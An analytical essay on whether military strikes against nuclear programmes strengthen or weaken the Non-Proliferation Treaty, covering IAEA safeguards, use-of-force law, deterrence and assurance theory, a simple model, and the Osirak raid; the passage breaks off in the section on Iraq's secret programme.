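# Enforcing nonproliferation by force: does it strengthen or weaken the treaty?

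## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and who enforces it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Around 180 states have promised in the treaty never to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, check that these states do not use their nuclear material to make weapons. The nonproliferation regime consists of the treaty, the inspections, the export controls of supplier countries and the penalties for cheating.

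Israel bombed nuclear plants in Iran in June 2025, and the United States did the same nine days later. Iran was a member of the treaty, and the plants were under IAEA inspection. *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (Horschig, 2025) records that Russia called the American strikes a "substantial blow" to the nonproliferation regime, while Australia's foreign minister endorsed them as necessary to prevent a nuclear-armed Iran. Whether the strikes damaged the treaty or upheld it depends partly on what they led other states to do, and partly on what the treaty requires and who has the right to punish a breach.

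### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Article I bars these five from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars all other members from making nuclear weapons, acquiring them by other means or accepting help in making them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

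In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline for achieving it.

Much of the trouble comes from Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear energy, because the treaty neither says that this right includes enrichment nor limits how far a state may enrich. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, producing reactor fuel at low levels and weapon material at about 90%. A state can therefore come close to building a weapon, which specialists call hedging, and still comply with the text so long as it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use. Before the attacks, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched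 further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). This stockpile was what most alarmed the attackers, but the clearest breach, and the one the IAEA formally established, was Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared.

Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain the events. The state judges its own reasons, and the article gives the Council no power to refuse. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A withdrawal bill has been before Iran's parliament since March 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), although Iran was still a member that November.

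### From an inspector's doubt to the Security Council

Each non-nuclear member signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares its nuclear material and opens its facilities to inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025 and that the agency drew conclusions for 179 states (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Until the early 1990s, the agency mostly checked what states declared. Because of the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, inspectors now also look for undeclared material.

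Inspectors may find that a state's records of nuclear material do not balance, or that a swab has picked up uranium where there should be none. Most such cases are what Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, describes as discrepancies, which the state soon clears up. If the state's explanation does not hold, the IAEA can ask for more access, including a special inspection, and its 35-nation Board of Governors can demand any step it considers "essential and urgent". Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

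On paper this chain is automatic, because the rule for each step uses the word "shall", as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out. In practice the Board has wide latitude, because nobody has settled what "non-compliance" means. By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–2008 had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered those breaches very serious but did not make a finding of non-compliance. Carlson attributes both lapses to causes including poor training and weak national oversight. That explanation may well be correct, but it was a judgement that a majority of governments had to make.

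The Board does not need proof of diversion to act against a state. The diplomats who drafted the model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s thought inspectors were unlikely ever to catch a state with a bomb, so paragraph 19 lets the Board act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and Carlson argues that diversion should look more likely than not before the Board infers it from unexplained facts. A refusal to cooperate can be enough for a non-compliance finding, even without a conclusion about diversion. A government that cites such a finding to justify bombing is therefore relying on something well short of proof that the state is building a weapon.

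Enforcement can be slow, as Iran's case shows. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance over failures that went back to 2019, but put off deciding when to report them. It reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Council met on 27 October, and Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda.

The IAEA's own penalties are slight. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds majority. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that any list of formal sanctions behind safeguards "practically stops" with these provisions of the Statute.

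Stronger measures must come from the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then impose sanctions under Article 41 or, if it judges these inadequate, authorise force under Article 42. Each decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

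Referral to the Security Council has worked in part. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 nuclear agreement suspended those resolutions. They came back into effect in 2025, though Council members dispute whether this was legitimate. Further Council action is unlikely because Russia and China are now opposed. The Council has never authorised an attack on a state for breaking its safeguards agreement.

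### A treaty with no enforcement clause

The eleven articles of the NPT itself contain no penalty for a violator and appoint nobody to impose one. The treaty mentions the use of force only in its preamble, which recalls that the UN Charter requires states to refrain from it. Under general treaty law, when one party commits a material breach, the others may in some circumstances suspend or end the treaty, but they gain no right to attack.

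In *Iran and the Changing Character of the Nonproliferation Regime*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Joseph Rodgers argues that hard power has always stood behind the regime's enforcement. His historical argument is persuasive, but most of his examples involve pressure rather than bombing. In the Ford and Reagan years, the United States warned South Korea that it would withdraw troops and impose sanctions unless nuclear weapons research stopped. Threats to abandon West Germany militarily appear to have had a similar effect there. A government can withhold a favour from an ally without the UN Security Council's permission, but it needs a legal ground to bomb another country.

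### When may a state use force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from attacking or threatening to attack one another. Apart from the target state's consent, international law firmly recognises only two exceptions: authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read those last words. On a strict reading, a state may defend itself only once an attack has begun. Many governments and scholars also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841, after a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*, that the necessity must be instant and leave no moment for deliberation. A preventive strike, which aims to stop a state from completing a capability when no attack by that state is yet imminent, cannot meet Webster's test.

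Defenders of preventive strikes answer that the imminence test does not suit nuclear weapons, because by the time an attack is imminent, the bomb exists and conventional bombing can no longer remove the danger. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, called such strikes a precedent for every future Israeli government. But a state that acts on this argument relies on a forecast of another government's intentions instead of evidence of an attack, and forecasts differ. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, while Israeli officials argued that the programme had already reached a critical threshold. Tarja Cronberg, in the European Leadership Network's *The militarisation of non-proliferation* (2025), concludes that the strikes on Iran were illegal and that they leave any state free to claim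 nuclear intentions as grounds for attacking another.

In 2004, a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted that a state may act in self-defence against an imminent attack. It said that a government with good evidence of a real but more distant threat, such as a hostile state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, should take the case to the Security Council. This is still much the better-supported view of the law, but it offers little help to a government that expects a veto.

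In resolutions of 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's General Conference said that an armed attack on a nuclear facility devoted to peaceful purposes violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. The IAEA (2025) repeated this in a report on Iran after the strikes. The 1990 resolution adds that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. But under the Statute the conference can only make recommendations to member states on such matters. An attacker will also deny that the facility was "devoted to peaceful purposes", and will find this easier if the IAEA has just reported that it cannot tell whether it was.

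"Enforcement" can therefore mean either force authorised by the Council or force that a state uses on its own judgement. In the first case, Council members have heard the evidence, a mandate sets the aim, and all UN members must accept the decision. In the second, the state chooses the evidence, the targets and the date, and may have other reasons for wanting to weaken the country it attacks. Israel, which never joined the NPT, attacked Iran one day after the Board's finding and fifteen months before the Board reported that finding to the Council. The Iraq war of 2003 is harder to classify because the United States and Britain claimed that earlier Council resolutions permitted it, while France, Russia and China disputed that.

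### Threat and assurance

Much of the argument over such attacks is about credibility, but opposing sides mean different things by the word. The credibility of the threat is how firmly states believe that a violator will be caught and punished. The American ambassador to the IAEA wanted to protect this when he said the September 2026 referral would "send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional". States also need to believe that they will be left alone if they comply, which is the credibility of the assurance. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran refuses to let inspections resume while the United States threatens further attacks, a position that appeals to a version of this assurance. The Board's finding against Iran weakens its appeal, but a government with a clean record might have the same worry.

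The treaty's text supports the assurance even less than it supports the threat, since no article promises to protect a compliant member. The five nuclear-weapon states have separately pledged, most of them with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but those pledges do not cover conventional weapons. A compliant state relies instead on the UN Charter's general ban on force and its own estimate of how others will behave.

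The treaty deters a government only if it believes both that building a bomb risks attack and that complying protects it, because deterrence depends on how much compliance lowers the risk. In an invented example, a government thinks it has a 50% chance of being attacked if it builds a bomb and a 5% chance if it does not, so compliance lowers its risk by 45 points. Then somebody bombs another member of the treaty. If the government concludes that builders now face a 70% chance of attack and that the risk for everyone else has not changed, compliance lowers its risk by 65 points and the treaty is stronger. If it also puts the risk for builders at 70%, but concludes that the target was attacked despite its inspections and that its own risk is 40% even if it complies, compliance lowers its risk by only 30 points, although punishment has become more likely than before.

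## How can an attack on a violator both strengthen and weaken a treaty?

In January 1961, while governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate was mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé thought this left out half of the problem, because a government tempted to cheat also considers how others will respond if they find out. If it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", he wrote, even very good inspection will not deter it.

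Iklé reviewed the possible reactions to a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and expected little from most of them. Roberts (2001) sets out Iklé's reasons in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. World opinion is weak because people forget. The injured state may overlook a breach to protect larger policies. Economic and political sanctions worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and Iklé doubted they would work without military measures behind them.

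Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. Restorative measures put the military balance back where it would have been without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had kept its word. Iklé meant that the injured states should give up on negotiated restraint and rearm, even though this would be a real burden on them too. He did not mean bombing, which nuclear weapons were about to make suicidal between the superpowers.

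The modern case for force applies his reasoning to weaker countries, which cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Roberts argued that pre-emptive strikes should be among the possible responses when a clear violation is also an imminent threat to peace. That case is narrower than the case for preventive strikes, which are made when the violator is not about to attack, but the argument about deterrence is the same for both.

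Iklé's distinction gives a reason to doubt that a precise air raid will deter other governments. A raid that destroys only a secret reactor is close to a restorative measure, since the violator loses little except a plant it had no right to build and the money it spent. To deter, an attack must also do wider harm, by killing officers and scientists, damaging the economy or weakening the government's hold on power. The more of this harm it does, the more it looks like a war on the country rather than the enforcement of a rule.

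Failing to act against a violator can also weaken a treaty. When Roberts wrote, Iraq and North Korea had both defied their obligations for years. He warned that if the major powers failed in both cases, other governments would see arms control as a "paper tiger". Some would leave the treaties, while others would remain members but secretly work on weapons as insurance. He also noticed that members take little interest in violations that do not threaten them. Middle Eastern states did not much care about North Korea's programme, nor East Asian states about Iraq's. The states most willing to punish a violator are therefore likely to be its enemies, so it is hard for others to tell whether they are enforcing the treaty or pursuing a quarrel.

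### Do treaties need punishment at all?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that punishment accounts for much of states' compliance with treaties. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove it. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find this assumption plausible because constantly recalculating the national interest takes a lot of effort, so officials follow the established rule. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel bound by law.

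Scholars of the management school attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances. They recommend clarifying the rule, helping the state meet it and settling disputes by consultation. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Where violations are widespread, they suspect that the original bargain did not reflect the interests of the states bound by it. Their account fits the safeguards lapses of South Korea and Egypt well. If poor training caused those lapses, a threat of attack would not have corrected them.

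The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accepted that compliance is generally good and that governments seldom enforce treaties, but disputed the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Because both make few mistakes, she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier music. Similarly, when states sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, they comply without any threat.

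Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty usually creates a large temptation to cheat, so it needs a heavy penalty. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, whether or not it matches the harm done to the other side. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Longer retaliation supports deeper cuts, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

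The arms control record gives this argument some support. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, did not need strong enforcement because it required so little. It cut the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and several signatories cheated on it. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Domestic politics held back the American response to the violations that officials did know about.

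The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they were deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how large its arsenal would have been without the treaties. That is a fair point, but it also shows that depth is hard to measure, because it depends on what states would have done without a treaty.

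The two schools disagree most directly about openness. Chayes and Chayes argued elsewhere that a high chance of discovery deters a deliberate violator even without sanctions, because discovery reduces what the violator can hope to gain. Downs and colleagues, citing Iklé, reply that discovery matters because of the reaction it provokes, and that this reaction is itself enforcement. *On Compliance* gives their reply some support. Chayes and Chayes write there that if the Soviet Union had built missile defences in breach of the 1972 treaty restricting them, the United States would have reacted with hostility "across the board", putting cooperation at risk for a long time. A Soviet government would have had good reason to fear that reaction.

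Both schools are probably right about different members of the NPT. The treaty requires little of the many states that never wanted nuclear weapons, and training and consultation will deal with most of their lapses. It requires a great deal of a government that believes its survival depends on a bomb, and only a serious penalty could keep such a government in compliance.

The treaty also lacks the penalty used in the tariff example, where a country punishes a rival's tariffs by raising its own. If NPT members responded to one illegal bomb by building their own, they would destroy the treaty they meant to protect. They have to use some other penalty, such as sanctions, the loss of an ally's protection, or force. In the tariff example, only cheating sets off retaliation, but force could also be used against a country that hasn't cheated. The case against preventive strikes starts from that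 problem.

### Why a stronger threat can fail

Monteiro, a political scientist who wrote on American power, said opponents must believe that they will be "punished if and only if they defy us". This requires both a threat to punish defiance and an assurance that those who comply will not be punished.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) used a similar idea to explain why powerful states so often fail when they order much weaker ones to change course. A weak state that yields shows that pressure works on it, which may invite more demands, so it may resist now to discourage them. A challenger could overcome this resistance by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much the target would lose by yielding, because military strength worsens the information problems in a crisis.

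A nonproliferation treaty states in advance what a member must do, so a government that opens its plants to inspectors and meets the terms should know that it has finished. It loses that assurance if the states threatening it also want it to give up its missiles, its allies or its form of government. Miller (2019), writing about sanctions for the Center for a New American Security, recommended putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes for this kind of reason. He also wanted sanctions relief to be prompt and meaningful after a deal, even if that meant lifting some sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme.

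Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an assurance dilemma. The steps that make a threat more severe and more believable also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will spare it. Suppose a president moves bombers within range and persuades the legislature that the target's leaders are dangerous liars. The target will believe the threat, but it will wonder whether the president could call off the attack if it complied, since voters and allies have heard for months that its leaders can't be trusted. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, adds that a target cannot really avoid punishment if the coercer is insincere about its demands. Pauly examines efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The Watson Institute's summary of the book, also titled *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed at coercion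 only about a third of the time.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A large military advantage makes a threat easier to believe because the stronger state could easily carry it out. It also makes the state's assurances harder to believe, because little would stop it from attacking a target that had complied. A record of leaving compliant states alone partly offsets this, but one attack that looks unprovoked can damage that record.

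Assurance matters this much only in some cases. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* uses a formal model in which threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them. A government that never feared attack needs little reassurance, and promising not to attack will not dissuade one that wants a bomb for prestige.

These works are mostly about the state under threat, but the effect of an attack on a treaty depends largely on the states watching. A bystander has received no demand or promise, so it has to infer from another state's experience how it would be treated, and it may decide that the case has no bearing on its own. In theory, bystanders should look at the circumstances and targets of an attack, though only evidence can show what governments have concluded from past attacks. A compliant government has little reason to worry if the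 attacked state had refused inspectors and the attack followed a formal finding and a clear demand. It has more reason to worry if the attacked state was negotiating, or if the attack was aimed at leaders as well as nuclear plants.

Attacking on mistaken evidence can do similar damage. In 1998, after attacks on two American embassies in Africa, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Roberts records that the United States apparently failed to persuade critics that the plant was involved in weapons work. If attackers act on evidence of that quality, even a state that complies fully could be attacked.

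Critics of preventive strikes also argue that inspections can give an attacker a list of targets. Inspectors receive a member's declarations and learn how its plants are laid out and which rooms matter. A hostile government could use these details to choose its targets. Satellites and intelligence services can find a large plant without the agency's help, so inspections may add little about its location. They are likely to add more about what a building contains and where a stockpile is kept. An attacker most needs these details, and they concern the things an owner can most easily move.

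Openness can also protect a state, because an inspector's clean report takes away the pretext for an attack. Which effect is larger depends on whether potential attackers respect clean reports. If they do not, a government that fears them has reason to declare as little as it can, and any later enforcement would lack the information it depends on. In a related criticism, the Carnegie Endowment argued that the Bush administration's reliance on pre-emptive force undercut alternatives such as stronger inspections. Carnegie still wanted to keep coercive options, alongside a much broader set of enforcement measures.

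### Putting the two arguments in one model

A government's choice depends on how much compliance lowers the risk of attack, how much harm an attack would do, and how much the government values the weapon. A small model includes all three. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it comes from none of the works above.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody attacks a cheater and stops its programme, and *q* the chance that somebody attacks a state that complies. Let *C* be the cost of suffering an attack and *B* the benefit of having the weapon. A state that complies expects to lose *qC*. A state that cheats loses *C* with probability *p* and gains *B* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*. Complying is better when

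(*p* − *q*)*C* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

The left side is the extra punishment a state avoids by complying. The right side is the benefit it gives up, reduced by the chance that an attack would have denied it that benefit anyway. The three cases below use *C* = 10 and *B* = 5.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*C* | (1 − *p*)*B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Cheat |
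| An attack on a violator raises only *p* | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 2.5 | Comply |
| The same attack also raises *q* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Cheat |

Supporters of a strike usually have the second row in mind and opponents the third.

Evidence that a strike frightened compliant states doesn't by itself show that it weakened the treaty. With *p* at 0.50, this government keeps complying until *q* reaches 0.25, so *q* could rise from 2% to 24% and the strike would still have helped the treaty. The gap between the two risks would then be 26 percentage points, slightly narrower than the original 28, but the state would still comply because a higher *p* also makes cheating less likely to produce a weapon. A successful strike has this advantage over a fine or a trade embargo, which makes cheating expensive but may leave the programme running.

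Iklé's argument concerns the two factors that make up *p*: the chance of catching a cheat and the chance that somebody then attacks successfully. If the first is 90% and the second is one in three, *p* is 0.30. Perfect inspectors would raise it only to 0.33, and the state would still cheat. Doubling the chance of a successful attack, with no change in inspections, would raise *p* to 0.60, and the state would comply. The same model illustrates his point about restorative measures. If the violator loses only its illegal programme in an attack, *C* is zero, and cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success.

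Depth corresponds roughly to *B*. At *B* = 5 and *q* = 0.02, the government complies once *p* exceeds about 35%. If the weapon is worth twice as much to the government (*B* = 10), *p* has to exceed 51%. Downs and colleagues describe this relation between temptation and penalty.

An attacker cannot make up for an indiscriminate threat by making it more severe. If *q* is as high as *p*, the left side is zero or less, and no increase in *C* can make compliance the better choice. But assurance alone may not be enough either. In the first row of the table, the state would cheat even if *q* fell to zero, because 3.0 is still less than 3.5.

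The model holds *B* fixed, which probably makes force look better than it should. Many governments want nuclear weapons to prevent an attack, so a government that comes to fear attack will value the weapon more. When *p* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.20, the state complies because 3.0 is greater than 2.5. If fear of attack raises *B* from 5 to 7, the right side becomes 3.5 and the state cheats. An attack can therefore weaken the treaty in two ways, because the fear it creates makes compliance seem less safe and the bomb more useful.

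The model also assumes that a state chooses once between cheating and complying. Real governments can hedge, and a hedger may face a far higher risk of attack than a state with no enrichment plant. A strike on a hedger might persuade other states to stay further from violating the treaty, which the strike's supporters would count as a success, or to violate it quickly and in secret. The model ignores attacks that hurt the cheater without stopping it, after which the state may still get the weapon, perhaps with more determination. It leaves out sanctions, the cost of the programme and the benefits of treaty membership, and it assumes that an attack would hurt a compliant state and a cheating one equally.

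The numbers are beliefs, and each government has its own. After a strike, an ally of the attacker may put its *q* near zero while a rival raises its own sharply. The same attack can therefore strengthen the treaty for some members and weaken it for others. A threat that the major powers make together might raise *q* less than one from a single enemy, since it would be harder to mistake for a private quarrel.

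### Why successful threats are hard to see

The record of past attacks cannot settle the question, because it leaves out the governments that the threat of attack deterred. A government that decides against a bomb because it fears an attack gives historians no attack to study, and it may leave no document explaining its decision. The governments that were attacked had gone ahead despite the danger, so deterrence had already failed in every case.

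Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 governments want a bomb and the fear of attack dissuades 16. The other four go ahead and are all bombed, which stops one of them. A historian who counts attacks will find that force failed three times out of four. That count leaves out the 16 governments that the threat deterred, which the historian could identify only by knowing what each government had intended. It includes only the four that were the most determined or the least vulnerable.

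Nicholas Miller found this pattern with sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have been ineffective at halting nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting new ones. Congress made the threat credible in that period by writing sanctions into law, and the United States began to impose them regularly on states seeking nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a profile by his former university, Brown.

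A state that depends on American trade, aid or protection does not start a nuclear weapons programme if it expects to lose them as a result. The states that do start one either depend little on the United States or do not believe it will act. Sanctions then fall mainly on the states that depend little on the United States, which can bear them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) found that dependent states had become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. From case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan, he concluded that a credible threat can stop even an active programme if the government is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

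In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald judged that "a significant body of evidence" supported his emphasis on sanctions. But the states most dependent on the United States often also had its military protection, and so had less need of a bomb. Some of the restraint attributed to fear of sanctions may therefore have come from confidence in an ally, though Miller's examples include South Korea and Taiwan, which faced grave threats and had already started weapons programmes.

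Miller's results do not transfer directly to air strikes. The sanctions threat he studied was in American law before most of the governments concerned made their choice, and it was tied to particular nuclear activities, so a state could see what would trigger the penalty and how to avoid it. In the terms of the model, *p* rose while *q* stayed low. Sanctions are also reversible, at least in principle, so a government can test whether the other side keeps its promise. A bombing campaign that begins during negotiations has neither advantage. The study is strong evidence that a threat can deter without leaving a trace, but that threat came with a fairly clear assurance that states could avoid the penalty.

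The selection problem also hides failures. A government that starts weapons research after seeing another country bombed will conceal it, and may succeed for years. Another may stay in the treaty but declare a little less to inspectors each year and train more engineers than its power stations need. These responses are as hard to see as a decision not to start a weapons program, so if no new programs are visible after an attack, we can't assume that its only effect was to deter.

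## Did bombing stop the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria?

Before its attacks on Iran, Israel had destroyed two foreign reactors to keep hostile governments from building nuclear weapons: Iraq's Osirak in June 1981 and Syria's Al Kibar in September 2007. Iraq went on to run a secret weapons programme many times larger than anything it had before the raid. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Both countries were NPT members. Inspectors visited Osirak regularly, but Syria had never told them that Al Kibar existed.

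### What Osirak could have produced

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971 and attributes it to fear of an Israeli arsenal. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that produces plutonium efficiently and could have made enough for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq Osirak, a research reactor that produces plutonium far less efficiently. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

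Any uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium, because the common isotope uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing neutrons. To collect enough for a bomb at Osirak, Iraq would have had to load extra uranium into and around the core, remove it after irradiation and separate the plutonium chemically. Reiter collected estimates of the possible yield. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. The last column below assumes that a bomb needs 5 kg of plutonium, Reiter's figure for the most sophisticated design, and that nobody notices the diversion.

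| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the reactor core could raise plutonium output to 10 kg a year, but doubted that Iraq could install one without the IAEA or the French noticing. The Congressional Research Service thought that producing enough plutonium for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

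Diversion would have been hard to hide. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and the agency would probably have installed cameras. Reiter reports that making plutonium for a single weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. Making the plutonium would also have used more fuel than research needed. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

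Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought the inspections would fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site, and it could have used the war with Iran to justify blacking out the cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout the 1980 episode and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel. This is convincing for the period when the French were there, but the contract required Iraq to admit them only until 1989.

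Inspectors could also do little about what Iraqi scientists learned. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that Iraq wanted know-how from Osirak in case it later acquired a better-suited reactor outside safeguards, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. If she is right, the reactor was part of a hedging strategy that even perfect safeguards might not have ended.

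### The raid and the Begin Doctrine

Israel had tried other means first. Its agents damaged the reactor cores in France in April 1979, and they may have killed an Egyptian engineer and two Iraqi engineers who worked for the programme. Ministers disagreed about bombing the reactor, mostly over how much diplomatic harm it would do. The head of military intelligence thought Iraq was five to ten years from having the material for a weapon, but Menachem Begin, the prime minister, acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years.

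On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew more than 1,600 km and destroyed the main reactor, which had not yet operated, in under two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Begin said afterwards that Saddam would otherwise have produced "his three, four, five bombs", and promised that Israel would allow no enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. This policy, which he expected later governments to follow, became known as the Begin Doctrine.

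Under the doctrine, Israel threatens to attack a state that it regards as an enemy and thinks is close to having a weapon, whether or not that state has broken its safeguards agreement. The treaty needs a threat tied to violations, but this one would give Israel's enemies no added safety for following the rules and would not deter friendly states from cheating.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq in Resolution 487. It called the attack a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system, said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no penalty. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that many policymakers and analysts saw the raid as an indictment of the nonproliferation regime because it showed that Israel did not trust the inspectors.

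### Iraq's secret programme

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. Jafar eventually ran the weapons programme. According to Reiter, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without "something to deter them with". In the earlier model's terms, the attack had raised *B*, the value Saddam put on having the weapon.

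Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear programme employed 400 scientists and cost $400 million. Reiter reports that it grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The raid may not have caused all of that growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb.

Jafar persuaded Saddam not to leave the NPT. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. IAEA inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was in ruins while his staff worked at sites the inspectors did not know about. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq to disperse its plants, hide their heat from surveillance and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

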